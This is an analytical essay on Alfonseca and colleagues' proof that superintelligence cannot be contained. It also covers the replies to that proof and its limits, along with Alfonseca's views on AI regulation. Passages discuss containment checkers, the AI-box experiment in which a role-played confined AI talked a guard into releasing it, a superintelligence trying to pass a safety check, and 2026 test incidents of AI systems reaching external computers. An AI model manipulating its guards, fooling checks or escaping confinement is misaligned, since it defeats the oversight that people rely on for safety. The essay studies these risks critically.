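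At the end of *The limits of mathematics*, Alfonseca reports a more respectable argument from computability to doubts about strong AI. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system as powerful as arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. In 1989 the physicist Roger Penrose asked how people can know that such a statement is true, and suggested that human intelligence must differ in kind from a computing machine. The usual reply is that people know only that the statement is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can prove this conditional statement too. Alfonseca presents the suggestion as Penrose's opinion, without saying whether he agrees.

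If Penrose were right that human judgement goes beyond any algorithm, the paper's theorem would not cover human guards, because it applies to them only on the assumption that they, like computers, follow some algorithm. People might then recognise harmful programs that no checker could identify. They still might not recognise all of them, since nobody has yet been able to tell whether Goldbach's conjecture is true.

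## What the result implies for real risk and for policy

Every day people run billions of computer programs that nobody has proved safe. Alfonseca and colleagues make this point in their closing discussion with a deliberately extreme example: nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app will not set off a chain reaction that transmits missile launch codes and starts a nuclear war. They also recall a 1965 Arthur C. Clarke story in which the world's computers take command of society as soon as the telephone network connects them. Nothing of the kind has happened, so people are confident "for all practical purposes" that the programs they run are not dangerous, even though no method can predict what every program will do.

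"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" says it is "not obvious" that anyone could be as confident about a superintelligence, because machines now adapt by learning, which makes it harder to assume anything about how they will behave later. Another reason, which the paper does not give, is that ordinary software fails often and in small ways, so people can find and repair the faults, but the first serious failure of a superintelligence might leave nobody able to repair it. Neither reason has anything to do with the halting problem, and the authors accept that computability theory cannot answer the question.

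"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" recommends no law, ban or pause. It comes closest to policy when it mentions that Amitai and Oren Etzioni argued in 2016 for "oversight programs", software that would monitor and audit AI programs and hold them accountable. It then warns of mathematical limits on using one AI to guarantee that another poses no risk of catastrophe. Those limits are a poor reason to do without oversight programs. Companies hire financial auditors even though auditors can't guarantee that they will catch every fraud.

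### Which errors are unavoidable

Programmers cope with other undecidable problems, such as checking source code, by accepting approximate solutions. Alfonseca and colleagues write that, at best, people deciding whether a machine is harmful would likewise have to live with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate."

A checker can go wrong by approving a harmful program or by blocking a harmless one. Theorem 1 rules out a checker that avoids both mistakes for every program, but it does not imply that some harmful programs must get through. Suppose a checker approves only the programs it can prove harmless within an hour and blocks everything else. Given a precise definition of harm, which the paper assumes, this checker never approves a harmful program, but it blocks some harmless ones. It therefore does not achieve containment in the paper's sense, which requires letting every harmless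 program run, but a regulator who feared catastrophe more than lost benefits might accept it.

The theorem therefore does not determine how much safety people can have, or how much usefulness they must give up for it. If the strict checker blocked nearly everything useful, its owners would be tempted to relax it, and then harmful programs could get through. If a relaxed checker approved one harmful program in a million, and its mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one of a million harmful programs would get past it is 1 − (1 − 10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or about 63 per cent.

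Calling the error rate "arbitrarily small" may also be too hopeful. An error rate is an average over some collection of programs, so a checker that is nearly always right about typical programs could still be wrong about a superintelligent one, especially if that machine is trying to pass the check.

### The press release

The Max Planck Society gave the public a much stronger version of the result. Its announcement said it would be "fundamentally impossible to control" a superintelligent AI, and the headline made the same claim. The theorem shows that no one algorithm can judge every program correctly, which does not rule out controlling such a machine by other means. The announcement gives the accurate version near the end, where it says that "no single algorithm" can solve the problem.

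The announcement also covers the option of isolating the machine from the internet and all other devices, but says this would make it less useful. That is a drawback, but it doesn't make isolation impossible. "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" adds that sealing a machine in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, would mean giving up its benefits, while letting it answer questions would give it a chance to manipulate the people asking. The paper cites a 2002 experiment in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and talked a human guard into releasing him. Roman Yampolskiy suggested allowing only yes-or-no answers. These worries about usefulness and human gullibility are sensible, but they don't depend on the halting problem being undecidable.

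Manuel Cebrian's statement in the announcement is more careful than the headline. He says that machines already do important work without their programmers fully understanding how they learned it, and asks whether this could at some point become uncontrollable and dangerous. This is a good question, but it is about not knowing what is inside a machine. The theorem would hold even if the checker had a complete, readable listing of the program.

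Iyad Rahwan's explanation is harder to defend. He says that an algorithm that commanded an AI not to destroy the world might "inadvertently halt its own operations", and that nobody would then know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped in order to contain the AI. The real difficulty is closer to the reverse, because people can normally see that a program has stopped but cannot always tell whether a running one will ever finish. Rahwan concludes that the containment algorithm would be unusable, but its owners could give it a deadline and keep the AI switched off unless the algorithm judged it harmless in time.

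### Arbitrary programs and particular machines

CSER replied to this coverage in February 2021, arguing that if the popular summaries were right, people would have to move money out of AI safety and formal verification (the use of mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification). CSER traced the paper's core argument to Rice's theorem and objected that the theorem covers arbitrary programs, whereas engineers build particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem.

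CSER acknowledges that the paper tries to close this gap by assuming that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs as subroutines. It replies that engineers could design the AI not to do so, and that even a machine that surpassed people at every task they routinely face would not need to, because the problems people care about are not arbitrary. CSER adds that a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any computation, yet nobody calls humans unpredictable in principle. This comparison is less comforting than CSER intends, since people often predict one another badly and get by partly because no single person is vastly more capable than everybody else.

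Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the main objection. They write that formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling, and that restricting a superintelligence this way would make it useless for the hard problems people would want it to solve.

This only partly answers the objection, because a program written in a language that can express any computation need not be able to perform any computation itself. The programming language C is fully general, yet in 2009 engineers proved that seL4, an operating system core written mostly in C, does what its specification requires. Hard problems do not require unlimited computation either. A climate model can run for a fixed number of steps, which guarantees that it will halt.

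The paper has the better case in practice. Engineers could write down what the core of an operating system should do, but nobody has written a comparable specification for "does not harm humans". AI agents also routinely write and run their own programs, so the industry has built machines more like the ones the paper assumes than the ones CSER recommends.

CSER also claims that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. That may be true of programs people write, but it is less reassuring about programs they find by searching. The paper gives an example, the *busy beaver*, though for a different purpose. A busy beaver is the Turing machine that leaves the most symbols on an initially blank tape before halting, among all machines with the same number of states. The five-state champion, which Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock discovered in 1989, leaves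 4,098 symbols after 47,176,870 steps. When the paper appeared, about 40 other five-state machines seemed to run for ever, but nobody had proved that they did, even though the machines are tiny and people had studied them for decades.

In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case and confirmed the existing champion. This gives some support to both sides. Particular machines can be analysed with enough work, as CSER would expect, but the work can be enormous even when the machine is very small. Alfonseca and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that a superintelligence, with many more states, would be harder still. But the number of states is a poor guide to difficulty. A program that prints a telephone directory line by line could have thousands of states, and anyone could predict what it will do. It matters more whether somebody designed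 the program to be understood. Modern neural networks do badly by that standard, because training searches through a huge range of possible networks for one that performs well.

CSER concedes that a program can be predictable in principle and still have consequences that nobody foresees, and calls this "a great potential source of risk". So the two sides disagree much more about what the theorem proves than about whether advanced AI could be dangerous. The 2026 incidents in which AI systems under test reached external computers are a practical problem of unforeseen consequences, which the theorem doesn't predict or explain.

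Real computers also have limited memory, unlike the machines in the theorem. A phone with 8 gigabytes of memory has a finite number of possible states, though that number is about 19 billion digits long. If nothing outside the phone interferes, anyone with unlimited time could determine whether a program on it will halt by running the program until it stops or the phone returns to an earlier state. The obstacle for a real machine is therefore what Alfonseca calls a practical limit, rather than the halting problem.

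### Machines built to halt

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model's outputs meet a given standard of alignment. They add that people can build infinitely many provably aligned systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. They therefore recommend that engineers guarantee alignment through the design, since nobody can always verify it afterwards. This recommendation is close to CSER's position, and their construction supports it.

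The construction works only if combining aligned operations produces an aligned result, which may not be true under ordinary notions of harm. Reading a patient's file and sending an email are each harmless, but a machine that reads the file and then sends an email may reveal a medical secret.

Melo and colleagues also want the standard of alignment to require that the AI always halts after a finite number of steps. A checker could then simulate the machine until it stops and see what it does. The requirement is easy to meet, since a counter that stops the program after a billion steps would be enough. But a machine can do plenty of damage before it stops, and HarmHumans(), the harmful routine in the containment proof, also finishes in a finite time.

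*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) continues the pessimistic line of argument. Its first part relies on Rice's theorem and on Gödel's. Its appendix proves Rice's theorem with essentially the same construction as HaltHarm, so, as with Theorem 1, showing that a particular AI is unverifiable requires a further assumption about that AI.

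### What worries Alfonseca

When he writes alone, Alfonseca worries mostly about what people will do with the systems they already have. In January 2020 he dismissed Asimov's First Law as impossible to program and proposed no replacement. In May 2023 he wrote on his blog that tools are neither good nor bad in themselves, that people will misuse every one of them, and that everyone has a duty to try to prevent this. His examples were false information from chatbots, job losses, driverless cars, autonomous weapons and trading algorithms that disturb share prices.

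In the same post, he said that fears of AI becoming conscious and taking over the world were unfounded. He wrote that a takeover could happen only if people were foolish enough to replace human beings in key positions with computer tools. He also repeated, without objection, the Future of Life Institute's point that AI, like a heat-seeking missile, can pursue goals without being conscious. He therefore allows that a machine without a mind could be dangerous, but he expects the danger to begin with a human decision.

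In *Hallucinations or Lies* (2025), Alfonseca reports that Albania had appointed a language model as a minister, and remarks that the "stupidity and incompetence of today's politicians know no bounds". He objects that these tools, which he refuses to call artificial intelligence, are unreliable. When he asked Google's Gemini for the title of a Jules Verne novel about an expedition to see a solar eclipse, it gave him two wrong titles. He then found the right one, *The Fur Country*, using a list on Wikipedia. He admits that his tests are not statistically significant, but cites an OpenAI study that, he writes, found such errors to be mathematically inevitable. OpenAI, however, concluded from the study that a model can avoid these errors by declining to answer when it is unsure.

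Alfonseca and his co-authors also worry about a machine that does exactly what people ask. The paper ends with a passage from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, about W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", which Alfonseca also used in his 2023 post. In the story, a couple wish for 200 pounds and receive it as compensation for their son's death in a factory accident. Wiener warned that learning machines are as literal-minded as magic, so people had better know what they mean before they give an order. This may be the most useful warning in the paper, but the theorem does not support it, because the proof assumes that somebody has already specified perfectly what counts as harm, which the couple failed to do.

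### The rules he favours

Alfonseca has been sympathetic to restrictions on AI for some years. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He thought such steps might give people time to consider the problems, but he doubted that six months would be enough and recommended caution. He added that the deeper question was whether a few people would use AI to control the rest.

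He returned to that question in *About the Encyclical Magnifica Humanitas. Can it be called Luddism?* (2026), which defends Pope Leo XIV against the charge of opposing technology. Alfonseca complains that about half a dozen multinational companies have accumulated great power and usually escape the control of users and governments. He supports "ethical and anthropological controls" on scientific advances that could harm humanity's future. He also wants it to be clear who is responsible when a system causes harm, and argues that uncertainty about this is why driverless cars are hardly in use. That was an exaggeration, since driverless taxis were already carrying paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities. He remains scornful of transhumanism and does not give superintelligence as a reason for the controls.

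Alfonseca argues that such controls are common sense by comparing them to the bans on chemical and biological weapons, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the limits that biologists set on genetic engineering at Asilomar, California, in 1975. Asilomar is the best comparison because the biologists also faced a containment problem. They could not prove that an altered microbe would be harmless, so they matched the strictness of laboratory precautions to the estimated risk and advised against the most dangerous experiments. Authorities relaxed many of the Asilomar limits within a few years as they learned more about the risks, although Alfonseca describes the prohibitions as indefinite.

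The biologists at Asilomar could list the experiments they wanted to postpone, but Alfonseca has not proposed a comparable list for AI or said which body should enforce it.
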